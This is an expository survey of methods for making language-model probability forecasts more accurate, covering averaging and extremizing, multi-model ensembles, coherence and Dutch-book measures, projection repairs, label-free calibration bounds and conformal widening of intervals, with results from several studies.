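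Some averaging rules can make consistent forecasts inconsistent. Douven also tests the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. For rain forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 it gives 0.69, and for the matching no-rain forecasts of 0.4 and 0.2 it gives 0.27, so the two results add up to less than 1. The ordinary mean of coherent sets of forecasts is always coherent.

For repeated runs of one system, the choice between the mean, median and trimmed mean hardly matters. In Alur and colleagues' experiment, the mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138 and the trimmed mean 0.1142. The choice matters more when some answers are far from the rest. On the same questions, the median answer in a survey of the general public scored 0.145, compared with 0.159 for the mean.

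### Pushing the average away from 50 per cent

Forecasters often "extremize" an average, or make it more extreme, before using it. The simplest way is to multiply its log-odds by a constant *d* greater than 1. With *d* = √3, a forecast of 70 per cent becomes 81, 30 becomes 19, and 50 stays the same.

Peng and colleagues say that forecasters may hedge by writing numbers closer to 50 per cent than their evidence justifies. If they do, every answer contains the same bias, so averaging can't remove it.

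The other reason is that forecasters may know different things. Suppose rain and dry weather start out equally likely. One forecaster sees a falling barometer, which is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, and gives rain a 67 per cent chance. Another sees a satellite image that is three times as likely before rain, and gives 75 per cent. Their mean is 71 per cent. But if the two signs are independent given the weather, someone who saw both should multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. This reason doesn't apply to repeated answers to one prompt, because they are all based on the same evidence.

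Alur and colleagues found that their system's forecasts tended to be too close to 50%. When they applied *d* = √3 to the mean of ten forecasts, the Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Correcting this shared bias therefore improved the score more than averaging had, even though averaging had removed nearly all the random variation. They took the constant from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to these questions. When they fitted it to a different set of questions, the score fell only to 0.1104.

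Extremizing makes an overconfident model worse. *FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) reports that events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave a probability of about 5 per cent happened 38 per cent of the time. With *d* = √3, extremizing would lower those forecasts to 0.6 per cent and raise their expected Brier score from 0.34 to 0.38. An experimenter therefore needs past outcomes to know whether to move the average away from 50 per cent or towards it.

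### Combining different models

Different models have different training, so their errors might cancel out better than those of one model asked repeatedly. An early test, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 questions from a live tournament. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of forecasts by 925 people. But 31 questions are too few to show that the two crowds were equally accurate, and the comparison doesn't show how much averaging helped.

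Douven compared more rules, using 15 models without search and 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, a neural network and logistic regression, which both learned from earlier outcomes how to weight the models, beat the best single model, the mean, the median and the mean log-odds. Logistic regression, which adds up the models' weighted probabilities and converts the total into a probability, did about as well as the neural network.

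Douven attributes the benefit to the models' diversity. But a learned rule can also stretch or shrink all the forecasts together, which corrects a bias they share. So its advantage over the mean doesn't show that the models' separate errors cancelled out.

Memorized outcomes also distorted the comparison. The large commercial models led the small local ones by 35.8 per cent on the original questions but by only 8.9 per cent on the uncontaminated ones. Douven had to learn the weights from questions whose answers might have been in some models' training data, which probably made the learned rules worse on new questions.

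Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. On 113 Metaculus questions, they scored all 101 combinations with no more than three forecasts from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Accuracy was scored on a scale where always forecasting 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The best team without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower than the best team overall, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other.

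The study is weaker evidence against using a single model than it may appear, because its limit of three forecasts per model ruled out a single-model team. The researchers also chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no margins of error. The similarity between GPT-5 and Gemini is the more useful finding, since it suggests that several strong models can provide little more information than one.

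*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model (2026)* describes how adding more models eventually stops helping if the same questions are hard for all of them. For example, if each model's error has a variance of 0.01 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average error can't fall below 0.005, however many models you average.

Peng and colleagues set a harder test, asking whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. They used ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, in 16 overlapping groups, with the models in each group answering the same questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models, combined with learned weights, matched or beat the group's best model. The count was 12 groups with three models and 11 with four or five.

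However, only 28.1 per cent of the 1,121 weaker pairs matched or beat the best model when combined with learned weights, and only 6.2 per cent did when combined with a simple mean. The researchers used the test results to decide which model was best and which pairs counted as successes. With about 70 pairs per group on average, some would do well by luck, so a user choosing a pair in advance should expect worse results.

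The learned weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can also correct a shared bias. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.4 turn forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.62, below their mean of 0.70. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating single models doesn't generally explain their results, but the simple mean still shows more clearly how well errors cancel out. It beat both members in 66 per cent of pairs.

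### When all the models miss the same fact

Tao and colleagues tested four models on 144 settled questions from prediction markets. They gave every model the same search results, recorded while the questions were still open. These are the Brier scores for the last forecast on each question.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Mean of four models | 0.219 |
| Median of four models | 0.215 |
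| Market price | 0.176 |

The mean forecast scored better than the four models did on average, as the identity guarantees, improving on their average score of 0.225 by about 0.006. But it still trailed the market by 0.043, and the models disagreed too little to account for that gap.

The mean forecast was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution, so it was much worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. The researchers had a Gemini model, which knew the outcomes, examine the forecasts that trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. This is one model's judgement, but another result also suggests that access to information mattered more. Changing the search provider moved one model's score by up to 0.043, while the four models' scores differed by at most 0.027.

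Averaging can't supply a fact that none of the models has read. Alur and colleagues had more success with a supervisor, a model that reads the ten forecasts, finds where they disagree and searches for information to resolve the disagreements. It scored 0.1125, compared with 0.1140 for the mean (lower is better). A supervisor that wrote its own forecast from the ten without searching scored 0.1168, worse than the mean, partly because it gave too much weight to outliers.

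The two studies also differ on whether models can improve on a market price. In Tao and colleagues' test, a blend that gave the market 80 per cent of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone. On Alur and colleagues' 1,610 questions, a blend that gave their system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111 and the system's 0.126. Their system ran its own searches, so it might have found information that the price did not reflect, but the two studies also used different markets and dates.

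### Combining evidence instead of forecasts

Averaging forecasts treats two independent signs of rain like two opinions about one sign. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining the evidence instead of the forecasts. The method shows a model one piece of evidence at a time and asks how strongly that piece supports each possible answer. A program converts the replies into likelihoods and multiplies them with a starting probability, as in the barometer example. The program keeps only one item from each source, so that two articles quoting the same weather report don't count as two pieces of evidence.

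They compared methods that all used the same collected evidence.

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast from all the evidence | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Mean of two such forecasts | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Averaging probabilities (a linear opinion pool) | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP, counting every item from a shared source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Averaging two forecasts took about as much computing as LEAP but gained almost nothing. Averaging two answers gives half the gain of averaging an unlimited number, so more repetition would have reached only about 0.248, a gain of 1 per cent. Alur and colleagues' system gained 4 per cent. The difference makes sense if much of the variation in their system came from each run finding different news, though the questions also differed.

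When LEAP counted shared sources more than once, its calibration became much worse because it was too confident. Multiplying likelihoods needs more care than averaging, which never produces a forecast more extreme than all its inputs. The results in the table come from a small diagnostic part of a benchmark that mixes forecasts with questions whose answers already exist. In the main comparison, LEAP improved the Brier score for three of five models and left it about the same for the other two.

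### An experiment to separate noise from shared error

None of these experiments varies repeats, wordings and models separately, so they can't show how much each contributes to the error. A better experiment would ask several models the same several hundred questions about future events, wording each question in several ways and repeating each wording many times. Once the outcomes are known, the experimenter can plot the Brier score of the averaged answers against 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers in each average. If the errors are independent, the plot is a straight line, and its value at 1/*n* = 0 is the score that unlimited averaging would achieve.

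Suppose this limit is 0.21 when averaging repeats of one wording, 0.20 when averaging across wordings, and 0.19 when averaging across both wordings and models. Then differences between wordings account for 0.01 of the error, and differences between models account for another 0.01.

The remaining 0.19 combines chance with shared error, and correlations between the models' errors can't separate the two. If rain has a true probability of 0.7 and two perfect forecasters both say 0.7, their errors match exactly every day, though neither has made a mistake. The experimenter can recalibrate the average on half the questions and score it on the other half. Any improvement on the second half reveals a shared bias. She can also repeat the forecasts with better evidence to see how much of the error came from missing information.

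The same data would test whether the answers vary around one latent belief. Suppose two equivalent wordings get average answers of 55 and 70 per cent over 25 repeats each, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the 15-point gap is too large to be chance, and more repeats would measure the gap more precisely without removing it. The gap could come from a bias in one of the wordings or from a model that switches between several orderings. In either case, the average of 62.5 per cent depends on which wordings the experimenter chose, and adding a third that averaged 40 would lower it to 55.

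## Does making probabilities coherent make them more accurate?

Besides averaging several answers to one question, an experimenter can adjust a model's answers to related questions until they all fit one probability distribution. She can do this as soon as she has the forecasts, whereas she may have to wait months for the outcomes needed to check their calibration. But many coherent sets of probabilities are badly wrong, so the adjusted forecasts may not be more accurate.

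### De Finetti's theorem and the size of a Dutch book

In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it, meaning no combination of bets at those probabilities that profits in every outcome. If some distribution agrees with every stated probability, then any combination of these bets has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so it can't make money in every outcome. The other half of the proof is more useful to an experimenter. Whenever the probabilities are incoherent, some combination of bets makes a guaranteed profit, even if the contradiction only appears when you consider a dozen events together.

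Andrews and Sarkar use the theorem to measure a model's incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee herself by betting at the model's stated probabilities. A bet with stake *b* on an event of stated probability *p* costs *bp* and pays *b* if the event happens. The bettor can bet for or against each event, but her stakes may total no more than 1.

In one example, a model forecasts a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. It assigns a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, she collects a third on one narrow ticket and pays out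 a third on the ticket she sold. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. She keeps the 0.0111 difference between the two prices in either case.

That profit is also the distance from the three numbers to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any one number. Making them coherent means closing a gap of 0.0334. Splitting the change equally moves each number by 0.0111, and any other repair moves at least one of them further. Andrews and Sarkar prove that, in general, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest that this largest change can be.

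The true probabilities of the events are coherent, so if the stated probabilities are incoherent, at least one of them must differ from the true one by at least the guaranteed profit. The actual error can be much larger.

Paleka and colleagues used a similar idea in 2025. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), they checked forecasts linked by negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities, and calculated how much improvement in the forecasts' score an adversary could guarantee. More consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Each of their checks covers one kind of relation, while Andrews and Sarkar's measure covers everything that the probability axioms imply about the chosen events.

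### Coherence and accuracy across fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. They divided the possible returns into four bins, which combine into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate conversation. They used two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025, or 100 stock-days.

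GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021. On 6 of the 100 stock-days, the profit was at least 0.01. The models gave four decimal places, so rounding could account for no more than 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199, about a hundred times as much. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave a similar order to ranking them by coherence, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

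That correlation is weak evidence that coherence improves accuracy, because more capable models may do better at both. Some of the models also had training data from after the forecast dates, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would look both accurate and coherent. A small part of the correlation is automatic, since incoherent probabilities can't all be correct. Mistral's figure means that, on average, at least one of its 14 forecasts was about 20 points away from the true probability. An error of that size adds 0.04 to the expected squared error for one event, or about 0.003 to the average over all 14, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst Brier scores.

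The accuracy ranking is also uncertain. Only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in Brier score, while 101 differed clearly in coherence.

### Asking together, repeating and adding remarks

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B only. When they added 16 questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, the model's incoherence rose by 0.0024, more than its original average. Adding events to a set can never lower its measured incoherence, so they also compared sets of equal size. In some sets, four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single-stock probabilities, while in others the joint probabilities were spread out and had no such total to match. Incoherence was still 0.001 higher when the totals had to match, and 0.002 higher in the same comparison across two days.

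Putting all 14 questions in one prompt, by contrast, reduced incoherence almost to the level of rounding error. A model given the whole list can estimate the probabilities of the four bins and add them up. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but asking about two loosely related events together increased it. The experiment did not measure the accuracy of these grouped answers.

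*From Prompts to Posteriors* makes the same comparison for events from ForecastBench. The researchers ask a model about related events, first in separate chats and then in one chat, and look for Dutch books in both sets of answers. The single chat is the easier test because the model can read its earlier answers, as Goldstein concedes in his argument for incoherence. A model that passes it could still give incoherent answers across separate chats.

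Averaging repeated answers helped GPT-OSS-120B only a little. Averaging can't increase this kind of incoherence, but in the stock experiment 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five repeats, so there was little random variation to remove, and most of the incoherence was systematic.

Irrelevant remarks could make incoherence much worse. Andrews and Sarkar added notes in which the user mentioned having had coffee, having a phone battery at 70 per cent, or feeling optimistic. Most of the notes increased incoherence, and one of the largest effects came from a user who said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 per cent. This would happen if the note pulled the model's answers towards 70. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 40 per cent and its complement 60. If the note moves both answers a fifth of the way to 70, they become 46 and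 62, which add up to 108 instead of 100.

Relevant information could have the same effect. Adding the company's name made the answers slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline as well made them much less coherent. The headline might still improve the forecasts, so choosing a prompt for coherence alone could mean leaving out useful evidence.

### Repair by projection

Projection replaces a set of stated probabilities with the coherent set that has the smallest total squared difference from it. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, gives a guarantee for this repair. If *p* stands for the stated probabilities, *c* for the projected ones and *o* for the outcomes, then, adding up over all the events,

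total of (*c* − *o*)² ≤ total of (*p* − *o*)² − total of (*p* − *c*)²

The total squared error therefore falls by at least the total squared change, whatever happens.

The proof is geometric and treats each list of probabilities as a point. The outcomes *o* are themselves a coherent forecast, the one a person who foresaw them would give. Any mixture of two coherent forecasts is also coherent, so every point on the straight line from *c* to *o* is coherent. No point on that line can be closer to *p* than *c* is, because *c* is the coherent point nearest to *p*. The angle at *c* between the lines to *p* and *o* must therefore be at least a right angle, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

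*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election to show what the guarantee doesn't cover. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. The larger win implies the smaller one, so it can't be more likely. Projection moves both forecasts to 0.45. These are the squared errors before and after projection.

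| Result | Total | Forecast for "at least 1%" | Forecast for "at least 5%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5% or more | 0.610 → 0.605 | 0.3600 → 0.3025 | 0.2500 → 0.3025 |
| Wins by between 1% and 5% | 0.610 → 0.505 | 0.3600 → 0.3025 | 0.2500 → 0.2025 |
| Wins by less than 1%, or loses | 0.410 → 0.405 | 0.1600 → 0.2025 | 0.2500 → 0.2025 |

The total falls in every row, by at least 0.005 (twice 0.05²). But the forecast for the larger win gets worse in the first row, and the forecast for the smaller win gets worse in the last row.

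The guaranteed gain is the square of the change, so it is tiny for small contradictions. In the stock example it is 0.0004 over the three forecasts. The gain can be large when separate forecasters each handle part of a problem. In one of Kotawala's examples, four language-model forecasters each took a different sector and estimated the chance that the largest American AI start-up to go public in 2026 would come from it. Exactly one of the four sectors could be right, but the probabilities added up to 2.50. Subtracting 0.375 from each to make them add up to 1 reduces the total squared error by at least 0.56, or 0.14 per question.

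Kotawala also tested projection on resolved questions. He took forecasts from four models, made each model's forecasts coherent, and then took the forecast for each question from a randomly chosen model. Projecting these mixed forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.014 for an event and its negation, by 0.008 for questions linked by "and", and by 0.005 for sets of outcomes where exactly one could happen. It worsened the score by 0.003 for questions linked by "or", but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Kotawala attributes it to a few questions whose recorded outcomes broke the assumed relation. The guarantee fails in such cases, for instance if "A or B" resolves as "no" although A resolved as "yes".

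Half of the groups had almost no incoherence and gained nothing measurable. Most of the improvement came from the quarter of groups with the largest contradictions. With a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 98 per cent of the mixed forecasts for exclusive outcomes were still incoherent, although their average distance from coherence was 39 per cent smaller.

In 20 groups, Kotawala showed each forecaster the other possible outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other forecasters' answers. This reduced the average distance from 0.519 to 0.298, but no group became fully coherent. Each forecaster could still set only its own number, unlike a model that answers a whole list at once.

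### Why no repair can protect one chosen question

Suppose the experimenter cares only whether the candidate wins by at least 1 per cent. Without some information about the outcome, no repair is guaranteed to improve her score on that question, and any change to the forecast could make it worse. Raising the forecast improves her score if the candidate wins by that much and worsens it otherwise, while lowering it does the reverse.

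She can't be sure of an improvement on average either, because the original 0.40 might be right. The contradiction shows that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, projection moves the correct 0.40 forecast away from the truth while improving the other forecast.

She can give the question she cares about more weight in the projection, but this mainly keeps its forecast close to the original 0.40. With twice the weight on "at least 1 per cent", both forecasts move to 0.433 instead of 0.45, and with ten times the weight they move to 0.409. The more weight she gives the question, the less the projection can improve its forecast.

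*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) proves a related result about calibration. Suppose a model's answers to "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" add up to 1.19 on average. At least one set of answers must be miscalibrated, but the answers about rain could still be perfectly calibrated, with all the error in the answers about dry weather. The experimenter can add any number of related questions, but their answers can never prove that the answers to one particular question are miscalibrated, unless logic alone settles that question.

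### Reading the reasons behind the forecasts

Someone given the two election forecasts would want to know the reasons for each. Perhaps the forecast of 0.50 relied on a recent poll that the other one missed. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to compare the reasons behind forecasts in this way.

The experiment started with 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. For each one, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, such as ones about the opposite event, the other possible results, and stricter or looser versions of the same event. Each group had about seven questions. GPT-5.1 searched for news, forecast each question separately, and wrote down its reasons. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read all the forecasts and reasons in a group and gave each question a new probability.

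The new probability is a token ratio of the kind that Wagner and Abend criticise. Their objection is weaker here because the researchers trained this ratio directly on the Brier score. The training also rewarded coherence and discouraged large departures from GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

The Brier score on the original questions fell from 0.1517 to 0.1375, a drop of 9.3 per cent. The table compares this result with those of other ways of changing the forecasts. Sum errors occur when probabilities that should add up to 1 don't. Order errors occur when an event gets a higher probability than a broader event that includes it.

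| Method | Brier score | Sum errors | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Mean of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were the two least accurate in the table. GPT-5.1 received the questions, the forecasts and the rules, but not the reasons behind the forecasts. Its revised forecasts satisfied every rule but were less accurate than the originals. The trained model was significantly more accurate than projection, but its advantage over the mean of ten runs could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

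Projection's guarantee covers all the questions in a group together, but these Brier scores count only the original question in each group, so the 2.8 per cent gain was not guaranteed. Scores on the original questions could even have worsened, because projection uses only the probabilities and treats good and bad forecasts alike. GPT-5.1 was worse at forecasting the opposite events, with a Brier score of 0.1765, compared with 0.1517 for the original questions. If the researchers had projected only each question and its opposite, both would have scored about 0.1524, based on the published scores and the average squared gap between the forecasts. That would have been a large improvement for the opposite events but a slight worsening for the original questions.

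Yuan and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time.

| What they removed | Brier score | Sum errors | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| The written reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| The reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| The related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Without the written reasons, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared, though the forecasts were still almost as coherent. Removing the reward for coherence made them much less coherent but did not change their accuracy. In the last row, the model read ten separate runs of the same question instead of related questions, and its accuracy hardly changed. These results suggest that the reasons improve the accuracy and the reward produces most of the coherence, although the researchers present coherence and accuracy as goals that their method achieves together.

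When Alur and colleagues had a supervisor combine ten forecasts without searching for new information, it did worse than their mean. The model that Yuan and colleagues trained on outcomes (last row) cut the Brier score by 8.9 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for the mean of ten runs. Such a supervisor may therefore need training to beat the mean, although the two experiments used different questions.

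Accuracy seems to improve coherence more reliably than coherence improves accuracy. Training on the Brier score cut the sum errors by half, even without a reward for coherence. Andrews cites a similar result from Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of events in 2025 and found fewer contradictions, though they hadn't trained it to avoid them. This is to be expected, because the true probabilities are coherent, so forecasts close enough to them can't contradict one another by much. Coherent forecasts can still be far from the true probabilities.

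### Lower bounds on miscalibration without outcomes

Experimenters can still use coherence to learn something about forecasts they can't score yet. Andrews and Sarkar measured it for forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and found an average guaranteed profit of 0.007 to 0.008 from betting against the forecasts. Kato works out how much such incoherence proves about calibration.

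Suppose a model always gives an event a probability of 0.8 and its opposite 0.8 too. If the event happens in a share *f* of cases, the two calibration errors are |0.8 − *f*| and |0.8 − (1 − *f*)|. These add up to at least 0.6 whatever *f* is, so we can tell without observing any outcomes that the average error over the two questions is at least 0.3.

When the answers vary, the proof has to allow for errors cancelling out. Kato's example has four equally common pairs of answers.

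| Event | Opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Suppose the event happens exactly when the model gives it a probability of 1, so that the answers about the event are perfect. The opposite of the event happens in half of the cases where the model gives that opposite 0.50, so those answers are calibrated too. Only the answers of 0.75 and 0.25 are miscalibrated, each by 0.25. The calibration error averaged over all the answers to both questions is 1/16, and Kato shows that no other pattern of outcomes could make it smaller. The average distance from coherence is 3/16, so an auditor who reported that distance as the calibration error would be claiming three times as much error as she could prove.

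Kato tested the method on four systems that sorted short texts into categories, including a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and a small Qwen model. In all seven tests of the preregistered analysis, the lower bound on the average calibration error was above zero, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. An eighth combination of system and dataset didn't pass the pilot stage. The bounds were between about half and nine tenths of the error estimated using the correct categories, so contradictions revealed a good part of the miscalibration, at least for these systems. Sorting texts is an easier setting than forecasting, though, because the experimenter can write many questions about each text and know exactly how they are related.

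A bound of zero does not prove that a model is well calibrated, because a model whose answers are always coherent gets one however badly calibrated it is. Kato therefore reads zero as "not refuted".

### Testing bets in the same way

De Finetti's result is a representation theorem, a proof that behaviour follows certain rules if and only if it fits some underlying belief or goal. Another is Afriat's theorem, which gives the conditions under which a person's purchases at different prices fit a single set of preferences. Andrews proposes using such theorems to test language models, because the experimenter needs only the model's own answers. A model that passes can't fail any further test of the same kind on the same answers.

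A theorem by Echenique and Saito deals with the harder problem of inferring a belief from bets when the bettor's attitude to risk is unknown. An experimenter gives the model a budget to buy tickets that pay if it rains and tickets that pay if it stays dry, then repeats this at different prices. The theorem gives the exact conditions under which all the purchases fit one probability of rain and one attitude to risk, assuming the model is not risk-seeking.

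One of these conditions is easy to check by hand. Suppose rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets 40 cents in one round, and the prices are swapped in the next. If the model buys more rain tickets and fewer dry ones in the first round than in the second, no probability of rain and no degree of caution can explain its choices, because it bought more rain tickets when they cost more. The test therefore avoids a problem with single bets, where a refusal might reflect either a low probability or loss aversion.

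Andrews knows of no one who has applied this test to a language model. A model could fail it without making an arithmetic mistake, because the conditions assume a single probability and the model might instead judge every bet by the worst value in a range of probabilities. Economists have developed separate tests for that kind of caution, and a model that failed the first test could still pass one of those.

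## Are ranges more reliable than averaged numbers?

An evaluator can check a 90 per cent interval for tomorrow's high in Oslo, such as 8 to 14 degrees, once she knows the high. A range for the chance of rain is harder to check, because she has to compare it with the weather on many similar days or test whether the model makes larger errors when its ranges are wider.

The interval for the high also involves an exact probability, because the model gives a 90 per cent chance that the high is between 8 and 14. If such intervals contain the true value only 63 per cent of the time, that is an ordinary calibration error. It is evidence against the model's exact probabilities, but doesn't directly show whether its probability ranges are any good.

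### Intervals for quantities are too narrow

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small commercial models on questions that need an estimate only to the nearest power of ten. One question was how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models' 99 per cent intervals contained the right answer about 65 per cent of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the right answer 63 per cent of the time when the target was 90 per cent, 59 per cent when it was 95, and 64 per cent when it was 99.

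The researchers suggest that a model has information about the whole distribution of possible answers, but uses only part of it each time and treats that part as the whole. If the part holds 65 per cent of the probability, intervals with targets of 90, 95 and 99 per cent should cover about 59, 62 and 64 per cent of the answers, which is close to GPT-4o mini's results. But a model that wrote intervals of about the same width for every target would also have about the same coverage for each.

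If the slices fall in random places, asking the question repeatedly can recover the full distribution. For a 90 per cent interval, the experimenter would take the 5th percentile of the model's lower bounds and the 95th percentile of its upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works under their hypothesis but did not test it. Averaging the bounds would not help, because the averaged interval is only as wide as a typical single one.

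One test built intervals from GPT-4o mini's token probabilities, adding the most probable powers of ten until their combined probability reached the target. Coverage, the share of true values that fell inside the intervals, rose to between 85 and 90 per cent. But at the 90 per cent target, the Winkler score, which penalises wide intervals as well as misses, worsened from 27.9 to 33.3.

Newer models have the same problem. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality, jobs and pay. They calculated the correct answers from raw data so the models could not recall a published figure. Depending on the model and the amount of reasoning, the models' 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6 per cent, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5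 per cent.

Some of the misses may come from unclear questions rather than overconfidence about the facts. For example, one question was what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", with no cutoff given for "extremely high". A good interval should still be wide enough to allow for that ambiguity.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models' forecasts on 1,000 questions about figures in the news, such as the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. The models could search a fixed collection of earlier articles. The target was for 90 per cent of a model's ranges to contain the answer, and none of the 11 models reached it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1 per cent, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest, at 61.5 per cent. Most models' ranges contained more than 80 per cent of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65 per cent of answers above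 100,000.

The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. In Hobor and colleagues' experiment, more reasoning widened the intervals relative to the estimates but did not significantly change coverage (p = 0.25). On the news questions, Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65 to 73 per cent between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, while GPT-5.1's fell from 77 to 76 per cent.

Opus 4.5 appears in both studies, and its coverage was far higher on the news questions even though the target coverage was lower. So a model's overconfidence on one kind of question does not reliably predict its overconfidence on another.

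Intervals that are too narrow on average could still be useful if the model widened them when it knew less. Qin and Andriushchenko report that wider intervals went with larger errors in every model. However, they divided both the width and the error by the true value, which creates part of this relationship. Suppose a model gives an interval of 80 to 120. If the true value is 10, the relative width is 4 and the relative error is 9. If the true value is 190, the relative width is about 0.2 and the relative error is about 0.5, although the midpoint is 90 away from the true value in both cases.

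*CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which models estimate causal effects from data, distinguishes intervals that are in the right place but too narrow from those that are in the wrong place. Suppose a model predicts that highs in Oslo will fall between 8 and 14 degrees. If they usually fall between 5 and 17, the interval should be wider. If they usually fall between 12 and 18, it should be four degrees higher.

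### How conformal prediction repairs intervals

Conformal prediction uses a model's past misses to widen its future intervals. For example, an experimenter could check a model's 90 per cent intervals for the high temperature in Oslo on 19 past days and use the misses to widen its later intervals.

1. For each day, she calculates how far the high fell outside the interval, counting it as negative if the high was inside. Suppose 12 highs were inside and the other seven missed by 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6 degrees.
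2. She multiplies 0.9 by 20, one more than the number of past days. The result is 18, so she takes the 18th smallest score, which is 3 degrees.
3. She extends tomorrow's interval by 3 degrees at each end, so 8 to 14 becomes 5 to 17.

If tomorrow is like the past days, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 past scores. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, so the new interval has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing tomorrow's high. This is true however poor the model's original intervals were.

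A higher target needs more past cases. For 95 per cent, she would take the largest of the 19 scores and extend the interval by 6 degrees at each end. For 99 per cent, she would need the 20th smallest score, but she has only 19, so she would need scores from at least 99 days.

Epstein and colleagues set aside 500 questions for methods like this, and the corrected intervals came close to their target coverage. At the 99 per cent target, GPT-4o mini's interval score fell from 238 to 109, so the better coverage far outweighed the extra width.

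Hobor and colleagues also brought coverage close to 95 per cent in most cases, but their intervals became much wider. Their new interval extends on each side of the model's best estimate by a multiple of the original width, typically 2 to 5. They describe the new intervals as 2 to 5 times as wide, but they are 4 to 10 times as wide because the extension applies on both sides. If a model estimated 25 per cent with an interval of 20 to 30, the new interval would be 5 to 45 per cent with a multiple of 2, and 0 to 75 per cent with a multiple of 5.

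The paper recommends at least 15 past cases for each model and subject, but a 95 per cent guarantee needs at least 19. The paper's groups had at most 30 cases. With 19 to 38 cases, the method uses the largest score, so one unusually bad miss determines the width of every corrected interval in the group.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Data from nineteen days in July therefore can't guarantee the coverage of an interval for January. A correction for one version of a model may also fail for the next. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that a correction learned from news questions would be too small for population statistics.

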